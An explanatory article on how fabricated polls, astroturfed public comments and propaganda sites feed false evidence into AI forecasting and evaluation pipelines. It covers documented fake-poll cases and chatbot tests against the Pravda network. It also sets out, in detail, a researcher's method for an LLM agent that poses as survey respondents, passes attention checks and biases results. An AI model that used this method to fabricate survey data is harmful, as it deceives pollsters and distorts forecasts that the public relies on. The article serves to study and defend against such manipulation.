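# Fabricated evidence and AI forecasting: how forecasters and evaluators can handle fake polls, data and reports

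## What is a forecasting pipeline, and where can false evidence enter it?

An AI forecaster is a system that gathers evidence about a future event and estimates how probable it is. It is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to read and write. Traders, companies and researchers use such systems to forecast election results, interest rate cuts and share prices. AI evaluators judge whether a claim, scientific paper or reported outcome is credible, using evidence they are given or find themselves.

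An AI forecaster gets its information about an election indirectly, from polls, news articles and market prices that reach it through several intermediaries. The forecasting pipeline is the whole process that leads from raw facts to a stated probability, including collection, publication, search and reading. Fabricated evidence is a poll, data set, article or report whose content someone invented or altered to change beliefs. It can enter at almost any step, and where it enters determines who can notice it.

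### From the voter to the official result

A forecaster might be asked, three weeks before a two-candidate election, whether candidate A will win. A polling firm surveys a sample of voters, often through an online panel that pays its members small amounts to answer. A fabricator can invent respondents at this stage, because one person or program can answer as many different voters. In a close race, a few invented respondents can change which candidate appears to be ahead. If 48 per cent of the genuine respondents favour A, and invented respondents who all choose A make up 5 per cent of the sample, the poll will show A at 50.6 per cent, and an honest pollster will publish that false figure unknowingly.

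After the interviews, the firm publishes a table of results with a sample size and dates. Someone can fabricate a whole poll at this stage by creating a website for a made-up firm and publishing a similar table without interviewing anyone. Because the firm that might have caught false respondents is itself the fabricator, only outsiders are left to check the poll.

News outlets then report the poll. Even when every real poll is sound, an article can credit a real firm with a figure it never published or describe a scandal that never happened. Such an article can easily reach an AI forecaster. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, point out that commercial search services index paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation outlets together with the major publishers, and that anyone can publish through these channels. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration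 Illusion*, make the same point about large news archives collected automatically from the web, which take in tens of thousands of sites with no vetting.

The next step is retrieval, in which a system searches for documents and gives some of them to the model. In the typical sequence that Lu and Zhang describe, the model writes search queries, and the search returns articles from before the forecast date. The model then rates each article for relevance and keeps the highest-rated ones. A summary of those goes into several separate forecasts, and the system reports the median. These steps select for relevance, and none of them checks whether an article is true. The model that states the probability may never see the articles themselves. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, gives its own bots a news summary under the words "Your research assistant says".

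Retrieval also gives a fabricator a reason to publish many copies of one story, in different words and under different names, because several may reach the model together and look like independent confirmation. Ordinary journalism creates a milder version of this problem, since twenty articles about one poll still provide only the evidence of that poll. Astroturfing similarly passes off organised or automated messages as the independent views of many people.

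An AI forecaster may also look at a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if A wins. A price of 60 cents implies a 60 per cent chance that A wins. These prices are useful evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that showing the market price to its system reduced error by about 12 per cent on questions from prediction markets. But a trader who is willing to lose money can push a price up, or trade between their own accounts to suggest wide interest. The forecaster then sees a real market price that misrepresents what informed people believe.

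Finally, an election office declares the result. The office is the resolution source, which is the sensor, map, report or institution used to settle a forecasting question. A national election result is hard to falsify because many people count and check the votes, but other questions depend on a single weather station or one organisation's map of a front line. If someone tampers with such a source, a correct forecast can be scored as wrong, and anyone who later uses the record to compare or train forecasters will be relying on a wrong answer.

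Experiments cover these entry points unevenly. Two teams, Zhang and Stadie (one team) and Lu and Zhang (the other), planted false news articles in their own archives. Neither tested invented respondents, manipulated prices or false resolutions, so their measurements apply only to news reports and copies of them.

### Error, selection and hidden instructions

Polls also go wrong by accident, for example when a sample contains too few young voters or a reporter miscopies a figure. Forecasters can learn how far a typical poll misses by comparing years of polls with results. Those past misses are a poor guide to fabricated polls, because a fabricator chooses the direction and size of the error and can change methods once forecasters adapt.

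Selective evidence is harder to classify. A campaign may commission five private polls and release only the one favorable to its candidate. Every number in that poll is genuine, so checking it won't reveal a problem, and it is more useful to ask what the campaign withheld. This kind of selection is misleading but isn't fabrication, whereas changing one figure in a genuine article is fabrication even if every other sentence remains true.

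A web page can also contain hidden instructions that tell a model what to answer, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. This is a separate subject with its own defences, because fabricated evidence can mislead a model without giving it any instructions. The false articles in Zhang and Stadie's experiments report an invented event but contain no instructions and no forecast, so a filter that looks only for commands would not detect them.

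### Probabilities, base rates and the Brier score

A probability forecast for a yes-or-no question is a number between 0 and 1. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the events she gives a probability of 0.8 will happen. A sensible forecast usually starts from the base rate, which is how often events of that kind occur. If candidates with candidate A's lead at this stage have won seven times in ten, 0.7 is a reasonable starting point, and news about this race should move it up or down.

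The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives A a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if A wins and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if A loses. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For someone who believes 0.8, the expected score is 0.16 if they say 0.8 and 0.17 if they say 0.9 to sound decisive.

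In the 2026 US Senate race in Iowa, superforecasters, people with a record of consistently beating the crowd in forecasting tournaments, gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52 per cent chance, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). The prediction market Polymarket gave him 43 per cent. Turek won, so the squared error was about 0.23 for the superforecasters and 0.32 for the market. Over 16 Senate races, the average errors were 0.086 and 0.101 if the Democrat won the uncalled race in Alaska, and the superforecasters were still ahead if the Democrat lost it. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, and 16 races are a small sample.

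A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the 500 questions that Lu and Zhang used, only 15 per cent of the events happened, so answering 0.15 every time would have scored 0.127. That is better than any of the AI forecasters they built on small models, which scored between 0.159 and 0.250, but worse than market prices, which scored 0.074.

### Two designs: the AIA Forecaster and the Grok system

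The simplest AI forecaster searches once, reads a handful of passages and gives one answer, while the leading systems search many times and combine many answers. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two of the leading systems from their published descriptions to attack them, and the numbers of agents, runs and searches given here come from the rebuilt versions. Both versions read a fixed news archive instead of the live web, so they show how the designs behave but only approximate the commercial systems.

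The AIA Forecaster comes from Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents, each a separate run of a language model, work on the same question without seeing one another's results. Each agent writes its own search queries, reads what comes back, decides whether to search again (at most six times) and gives a probability. A supervisor, also a language model, then reads the ten forecasts and the reasoning behind them.

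The supervisor looks for points where the agents disagree and runs a few more searches to resolve them, for instance by looking up a base rate or checking an agent's assertion. These searches draw on the same supply of news as the claims they are meant to test. Alur and colleagues gave the supervisor this narrow task because a model asked to weigh all the forecasts and settle on one number gave too much weight to outlying opinions and did worse than a plain average. In the rebuilt version, the supervisor's answer replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high.

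A last step corrects for language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 0.5. Alur and colleagues describe events with a true probability of 0.85 that models forecast at 0.6. The correction moves forecasts away from 0.5. With the setting that Zhang and Stadie used, 0.6 becomes about 0.67 and 0.8 becomes about 0.92. The correction uses only the probability, not the evidence behind it, so it also makes a forecast based on a false report more extreme.

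The Grok system, from xAI, is simpler. The model makes eight independent forecasts, searching up to six times for each, and the system reports their arithmetic mean. It has no supervisor or final correction step.

### How AI forecasters compare with people and markets

xAI entered its system in ForecastBench, a continuing public test that asks AI systems about future events and scores them as the outcomes become known. Its dataset questions come from time series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Its market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above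 the superforecasters' median on market questions, a first for a named AI system.

The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the Institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the gap grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a snapshot of human performance. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair because the two sides did not answer the same questions in the same months. A similar doubt applies to the AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues scored at 0.1076 against 0.1110 for superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, notes that this test used past events, and that the live test covered only 64 markets and compared the system with market prices, not with a panel of superforecasters.

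Metaculus runs the more direct contest, with people and bots forecasting the same questions over the same period. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer's individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised ones. Together, the two tests suggest that the best human and AI forecasters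 are roughly equal.

Markets remain harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench entrants with enough resolved market questions as of 11 August 2026. Of these entrants, 442 scored worse than the market price given in the question, and none demonstrably beat it after adjusting for the number of comparisons. On a harder set of 1,610 market questions, Alur and colleagues scored 0.1258 against the market's 0.1106 (lower is better), although combining their forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone.

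### What search adds

An AI forecaster could avoid most planted articles by not searching, but its forecasts would be considerably less accurate. A model has no information about events after its training ends unless someone supplies it. On the market questions in ForecastBench, searching improved the score of Alur and colleagues' system from 0.116 to 0.085 (lower is better). The gain depends heavily on the search method. On the wider benchmark, their weakest method, a few fixed queries to a general search service, scored 0.1217, barely better than the 0.1230 without search, while the best reached 0.1140. The best methods let the model follow up on what it finds, but this persistent searching also leads it to planted articles.

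Search can make forecasts worse even when no evidence is fabricated. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 150 markets from the regulated US exchange Kalshi. Each model forecast every market at five points in the market's life, once with web search and once without, and never saw the market price. Each model's skill score was 1 minus the ratio of its Brier score to the market's, so zero means it did as well as the market. No model beat the market overall. Four beat it just after the markets opened, when few people had traded, but none did just before they closed.

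Search raised the overall skill score of all ten models, by between 0.14 and 0.59, though it lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point. Every model improved with search on economic and sports questions, but seven of the ten did worse with it on political questions such as "Will candidate A win?" On those questions, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (a skill score of −0.005) but fell to −0.484 with it, an error nearly 50% larger than the market's. The size of the effect is uncertain because Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals and the political group holds only 30 markets. They suggest that the relevant political information may be hard to find on the public web.

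## What have fake polls and astroturfing campaigns done so far?

Most well-documented fabrications of election evidence are polls, and several date from 2026. In August a 21-year-old published three polls he had invented, and the mayor of Los Angeles promoted one of them. In October a second fictitious firm admitted it had been giving invented figures to leading poll trackers since June. Other campaigns have faked comments to government regulators or published large amounts of propaganda online that chatbots later repeated.

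### Median Strategies

Median Strategies appeared in August 2026 as a polling firm with a new website and no past work. It posted at least three polls that month, all invented, according to *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026). One showed Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of her challenger, city councilmember Nithya Raman. Another showed Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. A third showed Nevada's Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, leading by five points.

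The Los Angeles release was three pages long and had one sentence on methodology, according to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’*. It claimed that 85.23 per cent of people who had voted for Spencer Pratt, who finished third in the June primary, supported Bass. An ordinary poll can't measure a subgroup anywhere near that precisely.

Median had 21 followers on X, so the poll needed other people to spread it. The California Post ran a story on 13 August, and several local television and radio stations repeated the figures. Pratt shared the article to mock the idea that his voters would back Bass, and by the following Monday his post had 38,000 likes. Bass shared the poll as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum". Campaign leaders had read the polling memo and judged it legitimate because several news outlets had reported it, her spokesperson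 told the non-profit news organisation CalMatters (2026), but those outlets were all relying on the same memo.

The main independent aggregators, which collect and average polls, did not list Median. RealClearPolitics left its polls out too. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne noticed that the releases omitted basic facts such as who ran the firm, and Median did not answer when they asked. Mary Radcliffe, head of research at FiftyPlusOne, also found that the Wisconsin release did not give the source of its voter file or name the vendor that had supposedly surveyed part of the sample.

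The scheme lasted less than two weeks. On 17 August, after Noah Goldberg of the Los Angeles Times questioned the firm, it admitted that the results were fake and called them a "short-term social experiment". The Guardian then used domain registration and other web records to identify the maker as Rahil Prakash, a recent college graduate. In an interview summarised in Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*, Prakash said that he had worked alone, built the website with AI and wanted to see whether fake polls could spread easily. He apologised to the Bass, Raman and Hong campaigns.

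The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026), the main professional body for pollsters, responded by advising journalists to be particularly cautious when results are novel or unexpected. That advice would have helped in Los Angeles, where a double-digit lead was surprising for a mayor with low approval ratings. It would not have helped in Wisconsin, where Median's figure reinforced what most people already believed, as Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) points out. Genuine polls there had consistently shown Hong ahead by double digits, so an aggregator that checked Median's poll only against other polls would have found nothing wrong with it. On the morning of the primary, Polymarket gave Crowley a 3.6 per cent chance, but Crowley won by half a percentage point.

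### How prediction markets reacted to the Los Angeles poll

Within fifteen minutes of Bass sharing the poll, the price of a contract on her victory rose on Kalshi from about 63 cents to about 65. On Polymarket, roughly twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in her favour six minutes after her post. Peoples and colleagues note that trading had been thin, with a typical trade that week under $10, so the burst of activity was more unusual than the price change. They found no discernible movement after the Wisconsin and Nevada polls, which drew little reaction online.

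Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, followed the prices for longer. By his account, the Kalshi price peaked at 67.2 cents and fell once the fraud came out. The Polymarket price rose from 61 cents the day before the poll's release to 70 cents early on 17 August, shortly before the fraud was exposed. Other news and ordinary trading also move prices over several days, so the poll may not account for the whole rise.

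Kalshi regards the episode as a success. Its spokesman, Jack Such, told NPR that election markets are "a filter for misinformation" because traders who act on bad information lose money. He said the markets had barely reacted, while campaigns and news outlets treated the poll as real. Kalshi also cited its own study of the mayoral primary, in which a trader spent more than a million dollars backing Pratt and moved the odds for only nine seconds. The study supports Kalshi's claim less than it appears to, because other traders had good reason to bet against a large purchase with no news behind it, whereas a believable poll gives them a reason to accept the higher price.

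Critics see the episode as practice for fraud. Dayen compares it to a pump-and-dump scheme, in which someone buys a cheap stock, spreads false good news about it and sells to the people who believe it. He argues that there is no other motive for publishing a fake poll. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, which campaigns for financial reform, calls prediction markets "very easily manipulated".

The available evidence does not show that Prakash tried to profit. According to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, which carries the NPR report, Kalshi examined his account and found no bets on the races covered by his fake polling. A Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there, although Polymarket's larger overseas platform allows anonymous trading. Prakash denies placing any bets. Other people may still have traded on the poll,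 including people who believed it.

Kalshi has the better argument about the size of the immediate effect. A genuine 12-point lead would have been important news in a race where the market gave Bass a 63 per cent chance, so a rise of only two cents suggests that most traders either doubted the poll or never saw it. But the price did move in the direction of the false report, and on Dayen's figures it stayed higher until journalists exposed the fraud. Bass lost to Raman in November by almost ten points. An AI forecaster that copied the Kalshi price would have had a squared error of about 0.40 before the post and 0.42 after it.

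### Wedgewood Polls

In August, when Radcliffe explained how FiftyPlusOne had kept Median out, she warned that a more careful fabricator could have given "plausible answers" to her questions. Wedgewood Polls, a fabricator that appeared in June 2026, had already done so. *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that when FiftyPlusOne asked about its background, Wedgewood replied with an email naming its leaders and describing its start-up capital and plans. When The New York Times sent its own questions, Wedgewood told the paper who its pollsters were, where its money came from, and how it drew samples, contacted respondents and weighted the results.

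Those answers were enough to get Wedgewood listed. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the Times cited around 15 Wedgewood polls between June and October, and that Newsweek, MS NOW and Politico also used Wedgewood's figures. Decision Desk HQ, another election data service, later removed 17 Wedgewood polls from its lists and averages. The forecaster Nate Silver generally took midterm polls from the Times feed and did not usually screen them again. If one organisation accepted a fake pollster, its false figures could therefore end up in another organisation's forecast.

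FiftyPlusOne eventually found the problem in Wedgewood's raw data. Wedgewood said it had polled the Mississippi Senate race in mid-October through Pollfish, an online survey service. All 511 respondent identification numbers in the file had nine digits. EconoTimes' *Fake Poll Case Raises Questions About U.S. Poll Trackers* (2026) reports FiftyPlusOne's estimate that this would happen by chance less than once in 10^170 files. The probability would be that small if each number independently had about a 46 per cent chance of being nine digits long, because 0.46^511 is below 10^−170. The estimate depends entirely on how Pollfish assigns its numbers, since a real poll would show the same pattern if the service always used nine digits. The pattern was still a good reason to question the firm, which confessed when questioned.

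On 20 October, after FiftyPlusOne asked about the data, Wedgewood said on X that nearly all its polls were fabricated and that it had wanted to test how easily an invented firm could gain attention. It claimed that one crowdfunded poll in Nebraska was genuine. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *New Entrant Pollster Was Publishing All Fake Polls*, notes that the firm had a legal reason to call the Nebraska poll genuine, because raising money for a fake poll could be wire fraud. He rejects the claim that the polls were an experiment and suspects a political motive, perhaps combined with betting, but calls these theories tentative.

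The clearest allegation of harm comes from Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who was seeking the Democratic nomination for the US Senate. *Michigan pollsters react to fake polling scandal* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Wedgewood published a poll in June that put her support in single digits. McMorrow says her fundraising then "dried up" and reporters began calling to ask whether she would leave the race. She withdrew before the primary. Her account is plausible, but it doesn't show how much she would have raised without the poll.

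Genuine polls can have similar effects when they are wrong. In Wisconsin, Mandela Barnes left the governor's race two weeks before the primary, saying it had become clear who the nominee would be. He was referring to Hong, who ended up losing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes other campaigns that used unreliable polls to attract donors and discourage rivals.

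Wedgewood's polls seem to have done less damage to forecasts than to McMorrow's campaign. Silver said that removing them left his averages and forecasts basically unchanged. That is reassuring for races with many polls, where an average includes plenty of other results, but less so for races with few. Wedgewood had appeared to be the only independent pollster in the Mississippi Senate race, and nobody else had published a poll there since August. An AI forecaster searching for recent Mississippi polls in mid-October would have found little besides Wedgewood's.

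### The Florida pollster who changed real answers

The Public Sentiment Institute surveyed real voters in Florida's Republican primary for governor and then altered some of their answers. Its data showed Jay Collins, the lieutenant governor, with support in the twenties. The firm thought this was too high and suspected a fault in its text-message panel. It reclassified Collins supporters whose wider profile resembled that of another candidate's voters as supporters of James Fishback.

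FiftyPlusOne had begun investigating the institute for a different reason. Acting on a tip, it checked campaign spending records and found that the Fishback campaign had paid the institute $1,575 for polling on 9 June. The institute released a poll of the primary the next day and another on 30 June, and named no sponsor for either. When it released a third poll on 13 August, it stated that no candidate or campaign had paid for the research. In its own review, published after the primary, the institute admitted that it had reassigned respondents and called this the project's most consequential error. It also said that it had greatly overestimated turnout among young voters.

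The unaltered answers were closer to the election result. Collins finished in the mid-20s and Fishback received 10 per cent, according to Morris (2026), who works with Radcliffe at FiftyPlusOne. FiftyPlusOne removed all the institute's polls and banned it permanently. The New York Times had never listed the Florida polls. The payment and the alteration both favoured Fishback, but the records do not show that his campaign asked for the change.

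This kind of fabrication is harder for outsiders to detect than an invented firm. The institute had real staff and respondents, and most of its data may have been sound. A journalist who followed the advice to call the pollster would have reached someone who could describe a real survey.

### Research 2000 and Delphi Analytica

Fake polling is older than current AI tools. From 2009 the US political website Daily Kos published regular polls by a firm called Research 2000, including one that tracked opinion of President Obama. In June 2010 the site accused the firm of fabricating results, citing work by three outside analysts, Mark Grebner, Michael Weissman and Jonathan Weissman. They had found patterns in the published figures that genuine sampling would almost never produce.

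Research 2000 reported the percentages of men and women who viewed each politician favorably, and the simplest pattern was that the two figures were almost always both even or both odd. In real surveys this should happen about half the time, but it happened in 776 of 778 pairs. Someone could produce this pattern by choosing an overall figure, such as 50, then adding a few points for women and subtracting the same number for men. The results might be 54 and 46, or 53 and 47, but they would always be both even or both odd.

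The analysts also looked at how the results changed over time. Opinion usually moves slowly, so a tracking poll reported in whole percentages should often show no change from one release to the next. Research 2000's tracker for Obama changed in almost every release. Other series varied too little. A random sample of 600 people has a standard error of about two percentage points when opinion is evenly divided, so repeated polls should vary by roughly that much even if nobody changes their mind. People who invent data tend to misjudge how much random variation to include.

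Gallup reported at the time that Research 2000 denied the accusation. Daily Kos sued, and the two sides later settled, so no court ruled on whether the polls were fake. Morris treats the fabrication as established and says it went on for more than a year. The statistical evidence is strong, but these checks work best against a careless fabricator who types in totals by hand. Software that simulates respondents one at a time can produce realistic noise.

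In July 2017 a new firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll of Michigan's US Senate race in which the musician Kid Rock led the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow, by 30 per cent to 26. Conservative media picked it up, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas shared the news. Harry Enten of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight investigated but could not confirm that the firm was genuine. He had a reasonable suspicion, which nobody proved, that it was connected to traders on PredictIt, a political betting market, who could have profited by moving prices with a surprising poll.

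Commenting on Enten's article, the statistician Gelman (2017) recalled a 2008 survey that the consulting firm Prince & Associates had promoted and the Wall Street Journal had reported. The data might have been real, but the firm offered no evidence that the sample was representative. Reporters have long passed on surveys they could not check, and in some cases nobody ever learns whether the interviews took place.

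### Which fakes come to light

We can't tell from these cases how common fabricated polls are, because they include only the fakes that somebody noticed. Their makers drew attention because Median claimed a surprising result in a large city, Wedgewood released many polls and let outsiders see its raw data, and Research 2000 published hundreds of figures that analysts could compare. Someone who invented a single poll, kept it close to the existing average and answered a few emails might never face serious questions.

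Undetected fake polls could have larger or smaller effects than the known ones. A fake close to the polling average is hard to spot but changes the average very little. A fabricator with a financial motive, however, might prefer an obscure race with little polling, where one poll matters more and fewer journalists are watching. Without random audits that check the raw data of published polls, whether or not the results look odd, forecasters have no good estimate of how many fakes there are or what effects they have.

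Motives are just as uncertain. Median and Wedgewood both described their work as an experiment, but only after someone had started asking questions. Neither is known to have published a research plan or a date for revealing the truth beforehand, which would have made the claim easier to believe. The lack of a known profit doesn't prove the claim, since a person can trade through someone else's account or fake a poll for attention.

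### Fake public comments

Astroturfing falsifies the number of people who hold a view. When the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed in 2017 to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, it received more than 22 million public comments. The New York Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

Fake comments supported both sides of the debate. A campaign funded by broadband companies spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million comments. It paid marketing firms to find supporters, often by offering gift cards or entry in a prize draw. Most of those firms did not get people's agreement and attached real names and addresses to comments that the people named had never seen. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, though they had ignored warning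 signs. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software and invented identities to submit about 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules. Investigators did not identify who sent another 1.6 million.

An evaluator who only counted comments on the FCC's plan to repeal net neutrality rules would have seen a closely divided public. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, examined about 800,000 comments with unique wording and found that 99.7 per cent opposed the repeal. People who write their own comments are not a random sample of the population, so this figure doesn't measure public opinion, but it shows how far duplicates can distort a count. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 and said it had not relied on comments without substance. Nobody has shown that the fake comments changed its decision.

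Singel's method works when fake comments share the same wording, but a language model can easily write thousands of different versions. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, considered rules to reduce the sale of gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 comments opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI tools for advocacy campaigns. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

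The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that a political consultant had used CiviClick to organise the campaign. Agency staff contacted a few of the people named on the comments, and at least three said they had not written to the agency and knew nothing about the message. These denials show that some comments were false, but the share could be anywhere from one per cent to most of them. A platform can also help real people express views they hold, which is ordinary lobbying. The vote was close, so the comments may have changed the result, but board members also faced strong pressure from the gas industry and other opponents.

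### The Pravda network and chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media accounts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, and the group suggested that their purpose might be to influence language models, either through training data or through the pages that chatbots find when they search.

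NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and sells its data to AI developers, tested this in early 2025. It asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim it used a neutral question, a leading question and a request like one a propagandist might make, which produced 450 responses. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33 per cent of the responses, corrected it in 48 per cent and gave no answer in most of the rest. Fifty-six responses contained links to the network's articles.

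Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed the interpretation later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots, collected 416 responses, and found that 5 per cent repeated a false claim and 8 per cent referred to a Pravda site. The chatbots referred to these sites mainly when asked about narrow claims that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that such gaps in coverage, which they call data voids, explain most of the problem, and they saw little sign that anyone had successfully manipulated the models. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for including some designed to draw out false answers.

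The two results are compatible. NewsGuard selected claims that the network was actively promoting and pressed the chatbots on them, so its 33 per cent is closer to a stress test result than to what an ordinary user would see. The lower figures come from different questions and fewer chatbots. Neither test can show whether the network's operators intended to reach AI systems.

In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reported a broader test. It asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages, and found that 18 per cent of the responses cited sources linked to the Russian state. These sources included state broadcasters and went well beyond the Pravda network. The rate was about one in ten for neutral questions and about one in four for questions that asked the chatbot to support a false claim. Developers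 have since replaced most of the models in all three tests, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

Forecasting questions are usually worded neutrally, which should reduce the risk, but many concern events with little independent coverage. A typical example is whether Russian forces will capture a particular Ukrainian village by the end of the month. Few independent reporters can reach the front line, while the Pravda sites can publish the same claim about the village in dozens of languages within hours.

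## How easily can survey responses and data sets be fabricated?

Median Strategies and Wedgewood each had to invent a polling firm, which outsiders could investigate. A fabricator can avoid that scrutiny by getting invented respondents into a genuine firm's online survey. In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program to test whether a language model could answer surveys well enough to do this.

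### A respondent with a persona and a memory

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a two-layer program for answering surveys. One layer reads each survey page and extracts the questions and possible answers. The other, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in most of the tests), chooses an answer, which the first layer then enters.

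Before each survey, the program randomly draws a persona's age, sex, race, education, income, home state and party, using probabilities from census estimates. The model receives this persona and all the earlier questions and answers with every new question, which keeps its answers consistent. One 88-year-old persona reported having three children, then reported spending no time at children's sports events because hers were grown up. Reported rent rose with income, and the least educated personas misspelled words more than three times as often as college-educated ones.

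Survey firms try to catch careless people and simple bots with attention checks, such as a question that tells the reader to pick a particular answer. Westwood took 20 checks from published research and gave each to 300 personas played by the model. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. He also set tasks that are easy for a language model but too hard for most people, such as writing Fortran code, and the model declined 97.7 per cent of them. But it named 74.8 per cent of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical respondent.

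A short instruction to favour one party was enough to bias the answers. On a question about the 2028 presidential election, the Republican share rose from 38.3 per cent to 97.3 per cent with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1 per cent with a pro-Democratic one. The personas' stated party membership hardly changed, so checking the balance of Democrats and Republicans in the sample would not have revealed the bias.

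The program cost about five cents per completed survey. A typical survey pays $1.50, so even people with no interest in the result have a financial reason to use one.

To save time, Westwood generated the experimental answers without using the layer that fills in survey pages. The 99.8 per cent figure therefore measures how well the model answers questions, not whether a survey company would notice the program from its typing, mouse movements or account history. He separately showed the program entering answers on Qualtrics, a widely used survey service.

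### How many added responses reverse a poll

If a poll of 1,000 people puts candidate A ahead of candidate B by one point, 505 people to 495, adding ten fake responses for B produces a tie, and adding eleven puts B ahead. In general, reversing a lead this way takes slightly more fake responses than the lead multiplied by the sample size, which here is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. At Westwood's price of five cents per response, eleven responses cost 55 cents.

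Westwood did the same calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had an average sample of 1,599. Adding 10 to 52 responses, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead. At the average sample size, those numbers correspond to leads of roughly 0.6 and 3.3 points. Putting the other candidate ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 responses.

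A forecaster who looks at the margin would have little reason to react to a change of leader. In the poll of 1,000, the eleven responses turn A's lead of 1 point into a deficit of 0.1, a shift of 1.1 points. That is small compared with the lead's standard error from sampling alone, which is about 3.2 points in a poll of that size.

Fabricated responses are more dangerous when they affect many polls. Averaging ten polls of 1,000 people reduces the standard error of the lead to about 1 point, but it doesn't reduce a 1.1-point distortion present in all ten. Westwood simulated fabrication in only five of ten polls. Adding fewer than 30 responses to each affected sample of 1,500 was enough to make a narrow lead in the average look like a tie. Thirty responses shift the margin of one such poll by about two points and the ten-poll average by about one, without making any single poll look like an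 outlier.

### The dispute over managed panels

These calculations assume that the invented respondents get into the sample. In an online panel poll, a fabricator has to create accounts and wait for the panel company to select them. Westwood acknowledges this, and says that polls that recruit people through randomly chosen home addresses are probably immune.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) mainly object that Westwood's paper treats three different problems as one. A person may ask a chatbot for help with some answers, or may give an agent (a program that can operate a web browser by itself) a link to a survey to complete. An agent might also join a panel and keep taking surveys on its own. Westwood's results concern an agent completing a single survey. Panel companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep long-term records of each member, check devices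 and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys, and Westwood did not test his program against any of these safeguards.

This objection is sound, so passing attention checks is weak evidence about how many agents could survive in a well-run panel. The complaint about Westwood's code is less convincing. Rothschild and colleagues say that nobody can validate his central claims because he withheld the code. According to the October 2025 draft of his paper, he released the code that generates and analyses the responses and withheld only the scripts that submit them to Qualtrics. Other researchers can therefore repeat the attention-check tests but not the demonstration of data entry.

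Two of the five people who signed the reply disclose ties to Prolific, one as an employee and one as a former adviser. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026.

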